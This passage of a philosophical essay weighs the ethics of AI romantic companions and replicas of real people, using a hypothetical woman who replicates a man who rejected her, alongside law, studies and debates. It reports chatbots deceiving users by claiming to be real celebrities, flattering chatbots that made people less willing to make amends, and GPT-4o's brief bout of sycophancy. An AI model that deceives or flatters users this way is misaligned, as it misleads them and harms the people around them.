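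Celebrities are easier to copy because so much material about them is public. In 2016 Ricky Ma, a designer in Hong Kong, told reporters he had spent more than $50,000 building a robot modelled on a Hollywood star, whom they recognised as Scarlett Johansson. In August 2025 Reuters found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's platforms that used the names and faces of stars such as Taylor Swift and Anne Hathaway without their permission. A Meta employee had made some of the bots. They often insisted they were the real person, and some produced intimate pictures.

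In 2023 the American influencer Caryn Marjorie launched CarynAI, a voice chatbot replica of herself. It was trained on her videos and charged users a dollar a minute to talk to a virtual girlfriend. It soon began having sexually explicit conversations, which she said she had not intended. Agreeing to a replica therefore does not mean agreeing to everything it might do.

The most alarming cases involve people the maker knows. In 2025 James Florence, a Massachusetts man, admitted stalking a university professor. According to prosecutors, he had given chatbots her name and personal details, including her home address, and set them up to talk with strangers about sex and invite them to her house. He used the replica as part of the stalking, which made her far less safe than if he had only thought about her.

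### Whether a private replica wrongs the original

Suppose Anna keeps her replica of Tomas on a computer at home and never shows it to anyone. She could argue that people fantasise about each other all the time without asking permission. If she may imagine Tomas telling her he loves her, and may write the scene in her diary, it is not obvious why it would be wrong to have a computer write it.

The philosopher Carl Öhman called a similar puzzle "the pervert's dilemma" in 2020. Most people think it wrong to make a fake pornographic video of someone without consent, even for private use, but few think it wrong to have a sexual fantasy about them. Yet both may contain the same images and stay private. Öhman argued that the difference is not apparent when cases are viewed in isolation. In his view, fake pornography is part of a wider practice that mostly targets women and helps keep them unequal,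 whereas private fantasy is not.

That answer works less well for Anna, because her replica of a man who tells her about his day contributes little to the degradation of women. Two other differences between a replica and a daydream seem more relevant to her case.

One objection is that Anna built her artificial partner from things Tomas gave her for another purpose. He told her about his father's illness because she was a friend, and she has now used it to make a machine more convincing. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about a disease has not agreed to let an employer know. By this standard, Tomas can have a complaint even though Anna already knew everything she used, particularly if she uploads the information to a company's servers.

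A replica can also answer questions about Tomas that Anna cannot. She could ask it whether he had ever been attracted to her, or what he most regrets. If the answers are wrong, she may come to believe false things about him and treat him accordingly. If they are right, she has found out something he chose not to tell her. Making the replica more accurate therefore makes it more intrusive.

Tomas might also object that after he turned Anna down, she arranged for a machine with his face to accept her. She has not made him love her or taken away any of his freedom. Still, many people would be distressed to learn of such a replica of themselves, and would feel that its owner had treated their refusal as a technical obstacle. Anna can reply that Tomas will never know, but secrecy alone is not a defence, since people generally think that a hidden camera in a bedroom wrongs its victim even if he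 never finds it. However, a camera records what Tomas actually does, while much of the replica is invented, so it falls somewhere between a camera and a diary.

The replica of Tomas seems easiest to defend if he has agreed to it, and fairly easy to defend if Anna uses only her own memories of him and keeps it offline. It seems hardest to defend if it is sexual, draws on private messages and is stored on a company's computers. Any version could also keep her attached to him, which matters to Tomas too because she may keep pursuing him.

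### What the law covers

Most new laws deal with sexual images, especially their publication. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent, including AI-generated images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

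The Act would not prohibit most of what Anna does. It does not forbid making or keeping unpublished images of adults, and it does not cover text, voices or ordinary pictures. She could talk to a replica of Tomas every night for years, with his voice and his face on the screen, without breaking the law.

Some countries go further on sexual images. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the maker never shares it. In 2024 South Korea made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. The ban is part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Because it targets tools that produce intimate images, it presumably does not cover a replica that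 only talks.

Likeness laws cover faces and voices more broadly, but most target commercial use. California lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. New York's law also covers advertising and trade. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects voices, including simulated ones, and can make a company liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses. A firm that sold replicas of Tomas would risk a lawsuit under such laws, but Anna, who sells nothing, probably would not.

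Some proposals aim to fill the gap. The NO FAKES Act, which members of the US Congress reintroduced in 2025, would give people a national right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. In the same year, Denmark's government proposed giving everyone rights over realistic imitations of their face, body and voice. Both mainly cover replicas that somebody shares with others.

European privacy law has a different gap. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts what organisations may do with personal data, but exempts individuals who handle it for purely personal or household purposes. If Anna makes the replica on her own computer, the exemption probably covers her. If she uses an online service, the company must have a legal basis for processing Tomas's messages. He could ask the company to delete them, but only if he knew it had them.

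Harassment and stalking laws apply to what people do with a replica, as Florence's case shows. Treating private use differently from public harm is sensible in one respect, because enforcing a ban on private replicas would mean searching people's computers for evidence of their fantasies. But it also leaves Tomas with almost no legal protection from a replica that is private, clothed and polite.

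### How users treat other people

An artificial partner might also affect people it doesn't resemble, by changing how its user behaves. Kant thought that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people, and the robot ethicist Kate Darling has suggested that cruelty to lifelike robots might have the same effect. Kathleen Richardson, who started a campaign against sex robots in 2015, fears that owning something that looks like a woman and never refuses will encourage men to treat women as property. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that current products turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design and gendered and racialised appearances. If they are right, women who look like a companion could suffer from other people's expectations even if they never use one.

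A subtler worry is that users become impatient. Some people interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* described relationships with AI in which they could concentrate almost entirely on their own needs. The paper suggests that this could make the compromises of human relationships feel like a burden. In Swissinfo's *Digital love*, the psychologist Désirée Popelka says that an AI that always takes its user's side never corrects him, and she fears a generation that cannot cope with rejection.

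Among frequent users in the survey by Willoughby and colleagues, 60% wished that their human partner behaved more like their AI companion, and 68% wished that their conversations were more like the ones they had with the AI. More than 60% of the men and 40% of the women also wished that their partner looked more like it. These wishes do not show that users treated their partners badly. Some may already have had inattentive partners, and a few may have learned from the AI what to ask of their partner.

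Experiments give better evidence about behaviour. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford had people discuss a real conflict they had been in with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship than those whose version challenged them. The researchers measured only intentions, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted. But this reluctance to make peace directly harms the friend or partner on the other side of the conflict, who never used the chatbot.

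Other experiments suggest that people do not automatically carry their habits from machines to humans. In 2021 Alexis Hiniker and colleagues taught 22 children to say a nonsense word, "bungo", whenever a talking cartoon character spoke too slowly. Most of them later tried it on a parent, often as a joke, but only four used it when an unfamiliar researcher slowed down. Even young children seem to know that they should speak differently to different listeners. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, daily use of a companion had no detectable effect on people's relationships.

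Research on pornography suggests that it may take a long time to learn how artificial partners affect other people. After decades of studies, a 2016 review by Paul Wright and colleagues found that people who watched more pornography were more sexually aggressive, while a 2022 review by Christopher Ferguson and Richard Hartley found no such link for non-violent material. A link could also arise because aggressive people choose different pornography, just as selfish people may prefer a partner who makes no demands. Convincing artificial partners have existed for only a few years, and researchers have hardly studied their users' families and friends.

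The evidence against flattery is stronger than the evidence against artificial partners in general, and flattery is a design choice. A company could build a partner that asked Anna how her sister saw the argument, or told her that she had been unfair. Such a partner might be hard to sell, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering chatbot more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

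## Whether artificial partners evade people's dependence on one another

Suppose a company did sell an artificial partner that told Anna when she had been unfair, and that her family and friends lost nothing when she bought it. Some critics would still object, because they think that needing one another is a valuable part of human life and that artificial partners help people avoid it.

How widely this objection applies depends on how people use artificial partners. Anna's partner would be a supplement if she still saw other people as much as before. A housebound widower of 85 who has outlived his friends has little chance of human company, so an artificial partner may be his last resort. Artificial partners would be a general replacement if most people came to prefer them, including those who could easily find a human partner. An argument against general replacement may give the widower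 no reason to turn down an artificial partner.

Critics also differ about who loses. Some think the user does, even if she is happy, while others worry about the people who would have had her company. One could also think that a world where people need one another less is worse, even if nobody in it is worse off.

### Yudkowsky's argument from complexity

A friend once told Yudkowsky that he wanted to spend a million years having sex with catgirls after the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. Yudkowsky said he would get bored. The friend replied that he would modify his brain to prevent this, which horrified Yudkowsky. Two years later the friend had changed his mind, but by then Yudkowsky had begun to see artificial partners as a threat.

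His argument in *Interpersonal Entanglement* has roughly five steps.

1. Romance may be the most complicated thing people do. It combines kindness, negotiation and sometimes outwitting an opponent, and people underestimate how hard this is because their brains do most of the work unnoticed.
2. The complexity comes from two minds that respond to each other. Sympathy makes each smile or wince with the other, yet nobody designed either of them to suit the other's desires.
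3. A partner without a mind would provide the pleasures of romance without this entanglement, and turn a game for two players into a game for one.
4. Human life would then lose its most complex enjoyable activity and be poorer for it. Yudkowsky compares this to eliminating boredom or sympathy.
5. Giving everyone such a partner therefore runs away from the mismatch between people and does not solve it.

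Yudkowsky has in mind mainly a mismatch between men and women. A woman must spend nine months on having a child, while a man may spend perhaps a few minutes and, unlike her, may not know that the child is his. Yudkowsky thinks that such conflicts of interest shaped what each sex wants, so that most men are not what most women would prefer, and vice versa. As evidence, he offers his guess that gay and lesbian couples are happier on average than heterosexual ones, which a quick search seemed to confirm. Commenters suggested other explanations. Same-sex couples may feel freer to decide how to live together, and people who expect disapproval may become a couple only if they are unusually keen on each other.

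He can easily imagine that this could end with men retreating to their catgirls and women to their catboys, the men taking the east side of the galaxy and the women the west, and two new species going their separate ways. He calls this "kind of sad" and would rather make small psychological changes to both sexes. But he admits he cannot argue that his wish for humanity to stay together should bind anyone who does not share it.

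Given that admission, the argument supports hoping that people will choose one another, but not stopping those who don't. The argument is also mostly about widespread replacement of human partners. Yudkowsky worries that the peak complexity of the human species would fall, and it would not fall if a few million people took artificial partners while everyone else kept falling in love with each other.

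### The replies to each step

Some readers doubted that romance is so complicated. One thought that parenting and politics were harder, and another found his own relationship much less baffling than dealing with friends, strangers and colleagues. These doubts barely weaken the argument, which only needs romance to be one of the most complex things people do. Another reader noticed that the argument would apply just as well to politics, religion or food. A machine could give anyone perfectly agreeable company on any of these subjects, creating "an echo chamber for every mind".

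A more serious question is why complexity should be good. A marriage full of lies is more complicated than an honest one, but that doesn't make it better. Yudkowsky could answer that he values complex fun, not complexity alone. Yet Anna's three years of interpreting Tomas's messages have been complex and mostly not fun, so she has no rich romantic life for an artificial partner to take away.

One commenter gave the best-developed reply to the claim that a partner without a mind turns love into a game for one. A chess computer feels nothing, the commenter argued, but it really does try to win, and the world's best player might find it a more interesting opponent than any human. Designers could likewise build a partner that surprised its user, disagreed and made demands. The commenter added that if designers searched all possible minds for the best companion, they might find one far better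 than any human, so requiring partners to be human could deprive people of an enormous benefit.

Yudkowsky answered that a user who sympathises with a non-sentient partner either is deceiving himself into caring about someone who does not exist or has changed what he values. In Yudkowsky's view, a user who feels no sympathy misses a large part of love, including any closer union of minds that future technology might allow.

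This answer seems right about love, although it gives up some of the original argument. A checkmate counts whatever the opponent feels, but Anna's apology to a partner matters because she has hurt someone, and a non-sentient partner can't be hurt. A designer can therefore reproduce the difficulty of a relationship without what makes that difficulty worth facing. The objection then depends on sympathy, and much less on complexity.

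Other readers asked why anyone should have to choose. One, who was in a happy relationship and occasionally watched pornography, thought an occasional catgirl would be no worse. Another pointed out that people could leave their volcano lairs whenever they got bored, and asked whether anyone had feared the first grain stores because they made eating too simple. Chess gives this view some support, since millions of people still play one another even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But a chess player who practises against a machine is just as available to human opponents, while someone content with an artificial partner may not be looking for anyone.

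Yudkowsky's charge of running away also prompted the question of how that differs from solving the problem. One reader answered that couples can find happiness either by separating or by overcoming their differences, but overcoming them also brings the satisfaction of having done something hard. The same reader accepted that some problems are impossible, or so hard that separation is better. Anna's is surely one of these, because Tomas has said no and she ought to accept it, so she has nothing to work on. By contrast, if a couple quarrel about housework and each buys a machine to avoid the other, they have run away from something they could have worked on.

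Someone asked which was worse for "the losers in the mating game", a non-sentient lover or involuntary celibacy. Yudkowsky answered that celibacy might be worse but that both were pretty bad, which drew the retort that only a person fairly high "up the food chain" would see so little difference. The retort does not refute him, since people with partners may know best what a relationship is worth. But they are less reliable on what ten years without one is like, and they would lose nothing if others took their advice.

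### Sotala's defence of chatbot romance

In 2023 Kaj Sotala, who worked for a company that makes coaching chatbots, wrote a longer defence. He accepted that a chatbot romance is worse than a good human relationship, but thought it better than an abusive one. Someone with a chatbot to fall back on may therefore find it easier to leave a bad partner or insist on better treatment. Sotala also doubted that loneliness reliably drives people to find someone, because very lonely people may give up, or seem so desperate that they put others off.

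Sotala expected chatbots to become another kind of companion alongside human partners. He suggested that pets and novelists' characters were better comparisons for chatbots than the one people were using. Many novelists have long conversations with their characters, who can seem to act independently, and still marry and have children. People love their pets too and seldom stop dating because of them. One man he quoted felt so well supported by his chatbot that he wanted to give his wife the same support.

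A critic replied that a pet does not talk, flirt or have sex with its owner, whereas an AI partner that was beautiful, always attentive and more eloquent than its user would compete directly with people. Few users would leave it out of boredom, the critic said, because people in love do not usually want to end the relationship. The critic also argued that couples pass on ideas and habits when they talk, and that this helps hold society together. What Anna says to a machine reaches nobody else unless the machine also takes part in society. Sotala answered that nobody yet had representative data on how people who fall in love with chatbots behave towards other people.

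They also disagreed about what companies would sell. Another critic expected the most successful chatbots to be those that kept users talking. Sotala thought competition would favour chatbots that were good for people, because users can leave a chatbot more easily than a social network that all their friends use. He became more pessimistic in 2025, after reading about thousands of enthusiastic reviews that GPT-4o received when it briefly became absurdly flattering. He now feared that many people would sincerely believe such a chatbot was good for them. This considerably weakens his earlier defence, which relied on users noticing when a companion was bad for them.

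Another post, *AI romantic partners will harm society*, called for swift regulation and compared the situation with the missed chance to regulate social media in the early 2010s. One reader objected that the proposal would keep frustrated young men frustrated because their suffering was better for society, and compared this to Omelas, Ursula K. Le Guin's fictional city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. The comparison is exaggerated, but the difficulty is real. If the only reason to deny Anna an artificial partner is that other people might want her company, society is using her loneliness for their benefit. A critic can avoid this problem by showing that Anna herself would lose something by having one.

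### What users might lose

*AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (Helton, 2026) gives one argument that she would. The philosopher Grace Helton uses "friendship" broadly enough to include some romantic relationships.

1. The capacity for friendship, which includes giving and receiving care for its own sake, is one of the most valuable human capacities.
2. It is bad in itself for something to obstruct a person's use of such a capacity, as when someone keeps blocking her way along a pavement.
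3. A person who attempts friendship with a chatbot must fail, because the chatbot cannot care about her and has no welfare of its own for her to care about.
4. The relationship is therefore bad for her in one respect, whatever its other effects.

Helton does not object to using a chatbot to practise conversation or relieve boredom, and she accepts that relief from loneliness might outweigh the loss. But she thinks the loss can affect even people who know the facts, if they constantly experience the relationship as mutual.

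A commenter replied that a person who ties her own legs together, perhaps for a performance, is not wronged when she cannot walk. Being unable to use a capacity seems bad mainly when it stops someone from doing what she is trying to do. If Anna only wants a less lonely evening and knows that her partner cannot care for her, she may get what she wanted. The objection is convincing for users like her, but not for those who are trying to be loved.

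Helton's argument also applies to unreturned love between people. Anna tried to give and receive love with Tomas and could not, yet nobody concludes that she should have avoided him for that reason. Tomas might have loved her, but the machine never could, so it is a worse choice for someone who wants love. Still, Anna's case suggests that the harm in each failed attempt is fairly small.

In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, Symons and Sanwoolu (2025) ask what would be missing if AI companions worked perfectly. They imagine a world where nobody feels lonely, public health improves and people prefer AI companions to one another. They answer that close relationships consist partly of special obligations, such as those of a parent to her own child, which nobody has towards people in general. They also argue that human love is valuable partly because people have limited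 time and energy, so loving one person means giving up other possibilities, which an AI that can attend to any number of users at once does not have to do.

They consider whether designers could restrict an AI to a few relationships, or give it a limited supply of emotional energy. They reply that it still could not weigh obligations to particular people against fairness to everyone, because current AI systems compress all values into a single objective. This seems the weakest part of their case. Training a system on one objective does not prevent it from reasoning about several values, and a machine with only one user would rarely face a conflict between users. The point about obligation still holds, however. If the partner feels nothing, it could keep Anna company, but she would owe it no loyalty and could switch it off mid-sentence without wronging it.

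Sherry Turkle thinks this lack of demands is what makes AI companions attractive. She told the Harvard Gazette in *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) that people like chatbot friendship because it removes friction, second-guessing and the fear of being left. According to MIT News, she accepts that such relationships can be beneficial but warns that they may create unrealistic expectations of human ones. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, Turkle argues that friction is good because it comes from dealing with someone who is really different. A chatbot, she writes, "has no life in which you play a part", and does not care whether its user goes to cook dinner or to commit suicide.

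Turkle is most worried about children. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026) discusses her new book of the same name, which describes an eight-year-old boy in Chicago who uses one phone to talk to ChatGPT and to his grandparents in China, and regards them all as personalities he can reach by phone. Turkle fears that a generation raised with such companions will not develop the capacity for reciprocity, and mentions teachers whose pupils seem unable to put themselves in another child's place.

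Turkle's evidence comes largely from interviews and observation, so it is better evidence of why people like machines than of what machines do to them. Teachers cannot separate the effects of chatbots from those of phones or the pandemic from their impressions alone. Friction is also not always good for people. A woman may learn something about her husband by arguing with him over his wish to live in another town, but if he bullies her, she may learn only to keep quiet. Turkle's case is strongest for people who are still learning how relationships work and would otherwise learn from other people, and it has little force for the widower, who learned long ago.

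The philosopher Shannon Vallor explains more precisely how such a loss might happen. Comment's *Seeing AI, Seeing Ourselves*, a review of her book *The AI Mirror*, quotes her view that "we acquire virtues by doing". If machines take over the moral reasoning that people would otherwise practise, people lose their skill at it, which she calls moral deskilling. In an essay for a study of how AI may change people, Charles Ess, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, similarly writes that empathy and moral judgment need cultivation and practice (Ess, 2025).

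In love, the relevant skills might include noticing that someone is upset, apologising first and keeping a promise that has become inconvenient. Anna could go through these motions with a machine, but she would never learn from their effect on its life whether she had done them well. Whether her skills would decline is an empirical question and probably depends on how much human company she keeps. A pianist can play video games without forgetting how to play music, but will play worse after giving up the piano for ten years. Deskilling is therefore a minor risk for someone who uses an artificial partner to supplement human company and a larger one for someone who uses it as a replacement. It would also harm the people who have to live with someone who has forgotten how to apologise.

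### Dependence as part of a human life

Vallor and Turkle focus on what people learn from relationships, while Alasdair MacIntyre and Eva Feder Kittay start from the fact that people cannot do without one another. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre argues that people learn to think for themselves only because others first look after and correct them, and that adults still need friends to point out mistakes they cannot see. He describes networks of giving and receiving in which people often repay someone other than the person who helped them. For example, a woman whose parents nursed her as a child may later nurse a neighbour. StationLM (2026), summarising a podcast about MacIntyre, lists generosity, beneficence and mercy among the virtues that this way of life requires.

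An artificial partner can give help in such a network but cannot receive it. It can help and correct Anna, but this does not oblige her to help somebody else in return. She may still help her neighbour out of kindness, and MacIntyre's account suggests that people are more likely to do so if they remember how much they have needed others.

Kittay's version grew out of caring for her daughter Sesha, who loves music, bathing, good food and people, but has severe intellectual disabilities and cannot speak, read or do anything for herself. Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, argues that independence is a fiction, since everyone starts life dependent and most people become so again through illness or age. In her view, the ability to give and receive care is as much a source of human dignity as the ability to reason. She cites the psychologist Carol Gilligan's finding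 that some high-school girls understood dependence as the opposite of independence and others as the opposite of isolation. A society that values only independence will overlook what is good about being connected to others.

Kittay also distinguishes the labour of care from the attitude of care, and thinks the labour will not be good without the attitude. On this view, a partner with no attitudes could never provide good care, however well it did the labour. Kittay (1995) also wrote that who does the caring often matters as much as the care.

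Many disabled people have drawn the opposite conclusion from their own lives. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, said that independence means making one's own decisions, whoever does the physical work. *Four Paradigm Cases of Dependency in Care Relations* contrasts Kittay with the philosopher Anita Silvers, who wrote of people being "consigned" to dependence, and with Judith Butler, who stresses that dependence can be unbearable and can lead to aggression. Kittay acknowledges that carers have power over the most intimate details of a person's life and that this can be oppressive. Someone who needs help bathing may reasonably prefer a robot to a resentful relative.

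People inevitably depend on one another, but it does not follow that every reduction in dependence is a loss. State pensions made old people less dependent on their children for money, and few people call pensions an evasion. Children can still visit, and may enjoy it more if they are not also supporting their parents financially. A defender of artificial partners could hope that people who have them would likewise seek each other's company because they enjoy it, and no longer because they are desperate. The comparison is imperfect because a pension replaces only the children's money, while an artificial partner is meant to replace affection.

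An artificial partner would not make Anna independent either. She would rely on a company for comfort she once sought from people, and the company would owe her only what was in the contract. Kittay's argument is therefore a fair criticism of anyone who sells artificial partners as a way to need nobody. It gives much less reason to refuse one to a man already isolated by the deaths of his friends, since the machine does not cut him off from anyone.

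### The good of being needed

People also want others to depend on them, and a partner without experiences cannot depend on anyone. The Hedgehog Review's *Chatbots and the Divine* reports the philosopher William Hasselberger's argument that users cannot really care about an AI companion's good, because it has none. Anna can ask her partner how its day was, but the day did not go well or badly for it.

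Anna might still feel needed. Turkle found that people come to love what they nurture, in research that began with Tamagotchis, egg-shaped toys with a digital creature to feed and clean up after. Designers could easily give an artificial partner bad moods and a fear of thunderstorms. But if Anna stayed home to comfort it, her kindness would help nobody, and a friend who really was frightened might spend the evening alone.

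That friend shows how other people could lose out. The friends who would have comforted Anna could lose out too, because they might have been glad to help. Vallor likewise argued in 2011 that debates about robot carers concentrated on the people who receive care and neglected what carers gain from giving it, though she also thought that robots could help carers who were close to exhaustion.

A made-up example shows how this might affect a whole society. Suppose a friend's help on a bad evening is worth 5 points to the person who gets it, and being needed is worth 3 points to the friend. A machine gives slightly better help, worth 6 points, but nobody gains from being needed. If Anna switches to the machine, she gains 1 point and her friend loses 3. If everyone gives help as often as they get it, each person gets 8 points from every two evenings, one spent getting help and one spent giving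 it. Once everyone has switched, each person gets only 6 points over the same two evenings, so everyone is worse off even though each switch benefited the person who made it.

The result depends on whether people like being needed. If helping takes 2 points from the friend, each person starts with 3 and ends with 6, so the machines make everyone better off. The evidence from real people is mixed. In 2003 Stephanie Brown and colleagues reported on a five-year study of 423 older married couples. People who gave practical help to friends and relatives, or emotional support to their spouse, were less likely to die in that time, but receiving support was not linked to a lower risk of death. The researchers allowed for differences in health, but healthier people may still have found it easier to help. In 1999 Richard Schulz and Scott Beach found that older people who were caring for a disabled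 spouse and felt strained by it were 63% more likely to die within four years than people who were not carers. It may be good for people to be needed moderately but dangerous to be needed a great deal.

*Varieties of Doom*, a 2025 essay on the ways AI could go wrong, imagines the extreme case, in which other people are no longer the best way to satisfy any human desire. People would then feel inferior to the machines and might have no one to share that feeling with, because nobody would have a reason to put up with them when better company was available. The essay mentions the novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, where an AI avoids this by creating a circle of new friends for each person. Those friends are themselves people, so this solution would not suit anyone who wants partners without minds.

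The essay probably underestimates the strength of existing attachments. Parents do not usually abandon a dull toddler for something more entertaining, and old friends tolerate one another for reasons that have little to do with entertainment. New relationships are more vulnerable. People often get through an awkward first date because they want to stop being single. If nobody minded being single, many couples who would have been happy together might never reach a second date.

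If people in such a world missed nothing, a critic would have to say that the world was worse without being worse for anyone. Yudkowsky's sadness about the divided galaxy seems to come partly from a judgment like this. Many people share the feeling, but it is a weak reason to leave somebody lonely now.

### Supplement, last resort or replacement

Several recent writers accept artificial companions in some roles and reject them in others. Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who published a book on AI and friendship in May 2026, says chatbots cannot be ideal friends because they cannot care about anyone. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, she adds that many human friendships are not ideal either but are still useful or enjoyable. She thinks chatbots can be good in the same way, but she calls a world where they replace human relationships a dystopia, however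 much fun the chatbots are. Symons and Sanwoolu's objections apply even to perfect companions, but they expect very isolated people to be better off with an artificial companion if nothing can be done about their isolation.

Others would use AI to bring people together. The Prindle Institute (2025) sees no particular ethical problem in asking ChatGPT to find local events or help write a message asking someone out, and distinguishes this from making the AI the companion. *The rise of chatbot “friends”* (2025) adapts Nyholm and Frank's 2019 suggestion that makers of sex robots should try to offer them as a transition to human relationships or as training for them. Reminding users that the chatbot is not a person would also help.

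These roles are easier to separate in theory than in practice. Anna may start by talking to her artificial partner only after her friends have gone to bed, then leave a party early to do so, and a year later have stopped going to parties, without ever having decided to replace anyone. The Gibbons Institute's *AI Companions* expresses sympathy for people who turn to a machine after others have hurt them, but raises the concern that the safer option will discourage them from trying again.

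It is also hard to know for whom an AI partner is a last resort. A man who is sure at 22 that no one will ever love him may be married at 30. One of Sotala's critics suggested restricting AI partners to groups such as people over 30 or 40, people who had lost a spouse and people with severe depression. Age and widowhood are easy to check but are weak evidence of a person's prospects, and severely depressed people may be among those most at risk from depending on a machine. If officials judged prospects directly, they would have to certify that an applicant was unlikely ever to find love, which few people would want.

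A general restriction avoids such judgments but also affects people who have nobody else. China's rules against encouraging emotional dependence on AI took effect on 15 July 2026. According to *Loving Something Unsupervised*, a blog post critical of the rules, a woman in Zhejiang who believed she was in a relationship with an AI agent on the chatbot Doubao lost it overnight. The rules may have helped her husband if she had one and had been neglecting him, but if she had nobody, they took away her companion without giving anyone else her company.

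## What people without a partner are owed, and other ways to help them

A law that takes away a lonely woman's companion is easier to call unjust if she had some claim to company. Nozick thought that nobody has a claim to a partner. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he remarked that a free society does not distribute shares of wealth, just as it does not distribute mates. The overall pattern results from people's choices about whom to marry and whom to trade with, so nobody is in a position to distribute partners unfairly.

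Nozick expected his readers to agree that society shouldn't redistribute mates, and he used the comparison to argue against redistributing money. But someone who thinks society should correct an unfair distribution of money may wonder, by the same comparison, why it should do nothing about love.

### The dispute over redistributing sex

In April 2018 a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto after praising an "incel rebellion" online. "Incel", short for "involuntary celibate", usually refers to an online subculture of men who blame women for refusing them. A few days later the economist Robin Hanson (2018) suggested in a blog post, *Two Types of Envy*, that people with little access to sex might suffer about as much as people with little money. He found it odd that those who worry about one inequality rarely worry about the other. Many readers accused him of advocating rape. He answered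 that he had mentioned cash compensation, which might make people more attractive or let them pay for legal prostitution, and that others had suggested promoting monogamy.

Hanson set out the argument more fully in *Comparing Income & Sex Redistribution*. If an extra unit of something is worth more to people who have little of it, an unequal distribution is regrettable, other things being equal. Most income comes from employers and employees pairing up, and either can refuse the other. Governments reduce income inequality without forcing anyone to hire anyone, so he thought they could also reduce sexual inequality while leaving everyone free to refuse a partner.

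The journalist Alexandra Scaggs objected that sex, unlike income, cannot be transferred from one person to another. Hanson, in *Responses to Sex Inequality Critics*, replied that jobs cannot be transferred either. That is true, but governments mostly redistribute wages, not jobs. The state can tax Dina's large salary and give the money to Fay, who can buy as much with it as Dina could. But if Adam and Bilal both love Dina, the state cannot transfer Bilal's love to Fay. One of Hanson's readers added that people can enjoy food whether they earned it or the state gave it to them, but that a relationship is worth having partly because the other person chose it. Even two people who would have picked each other might hate being assigned to each other.

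Hanson's comparison still supports policies that change how people live and meet. The philosopher Tyler Zimmer proposed taxing the rich and shortening the working day, because money worries and exhaustion get in the way of a good sex life. Hanson thought this would be poorly targeted at people without partners, since many of them are not poor. Holbo (2018), in *Own Troll*, pointed out that it is easy to explain why someone might favour redistribution but not rape. This is a good answer to anyone who proposes force, but it isn't an objection to shorter working days or cheaper housing.

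In *The Redistribution of Sex*, the columnist Ross Douthat took Hanson's question as a sign of things to come. He predicted that society would gradually accept some kind of right to sex, without formally debating it, and would look to sex workers and sex robots to fulfil it. He doubted that either could provide real fulfilment, and described a conservative alternative, reviving respect for monogamy, chastity and celibacy. Salon's *Sexbots aren't the answer to misogynist incel rage* (2018) replied that incels want women to give them sex and don't want to buy it, so robots would not end their anger. Their demand is an ugly version of the wish to be chosen, because it denies women the freedom that makes being chosen worth anything. Most people without partners make no such demand. In an article that Hanson quotes, the writer Jia Tolentino reported that none of the people she interviewed thought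 anyone owed them sex.

### Desire and politics

In *Does anyone have the right to sex?*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2018) agrees that nobody owes anyone sex, but argues that who is desired is still partly a political question. She describes a web series in which two users of the gay dating app Grindr, one white and one Asian, swapped profiles. Hardly anyone approached the white man when he used the Asian man's profile, and those who did mostly had a fetish for Asian men.

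Srinivasan also responds to a comparison by the writer Rebecca Solnit, who had said that nobody is oppressed by not getting a bite of someone else's sandwich. Srinivasan imagines a girl who comes home from school and says the other children share their sandwiches with everyone but her. Her parents suspect that this is because she is disabled or brown. No child has to share with her, but her parents would not think it enough to say so. A teacher could fairly introduce a rule about sharing sandwiches, but a state that did the same for sex would be authoritarian, and Srinivasan rejects the idea. She mentions the nineteenth-century utopian Charles Fourier, who wanted to guarantee everyone a "sexual minimum" provided by an "amorous nobility".

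She suggests that people may have a duty to change their desires as best they can. The writer Lindy West, for example, studied photographs of fat women and asked herself what it would be like to see them as beautiful. Only the people who do the refusing can carry out this remedy, since it is their desires that must change. If men in general overlooked Anna because she used a wheelchair, the remedy might help her, and she would have a complaint about her culture, though not against any particular man. It would probably not help her with Tomas, who knows her well and may have no prejudice to overcome.

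In 2021 Hanson complained that Srinivasan had never explained why society should redistribute income but not sex. Srinivasan had given part of an answer in a published exchange with Solnit, where she said that hunger can excuse theft but a lack of sex never excuses rape. So one person's need for food can outweigh another's claim to a loaf of bread, but Anna's need for love, however great, cannot outweigh Tomas's refusal.

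### The case for supplying substitutes

If no one may be made to be another person's partner, a machine looks like an attractive alternative. Suk Gersen (2019) notes in *Sex Lex Machina* that David Levy, a chess master and writer on AI, predicted that humans would love, befriend and marry robots by 2050. Part of his reasoning, which Danaher summarises for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, is that people pay for sex because they want variety, few complications or a feeling of emotional connection, or because they have had no success elsewhere, and that robots could satisfy all four motives. Levy also thought the world would be much happier if everyone capable of love had someone to love. His argument is a reasonable basis for predicting that robots will find customers, but it does little to establish what anyone is owed.

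The philosopher Neil McArthur comes closer to an argument from justice in "The Case for Sexbots", a chapter of the 2017 collection *Robot Sex*. He argues that robots could make sexual satisfaction less unequal by helping people who have no partner because of disability, psychological difficulties or a local shortage of the other sex. They could also help couples with different sexual appetites. But progress may be slow. McArthur told Turner in an interview for *The pros and cons of having sex with robots* that humanlike robots were the slowest-developing part of sexual technology. *Confronting Emerging New Technology*, McClelland's (2017) critical review of the collection, refers to their "alleged advent".

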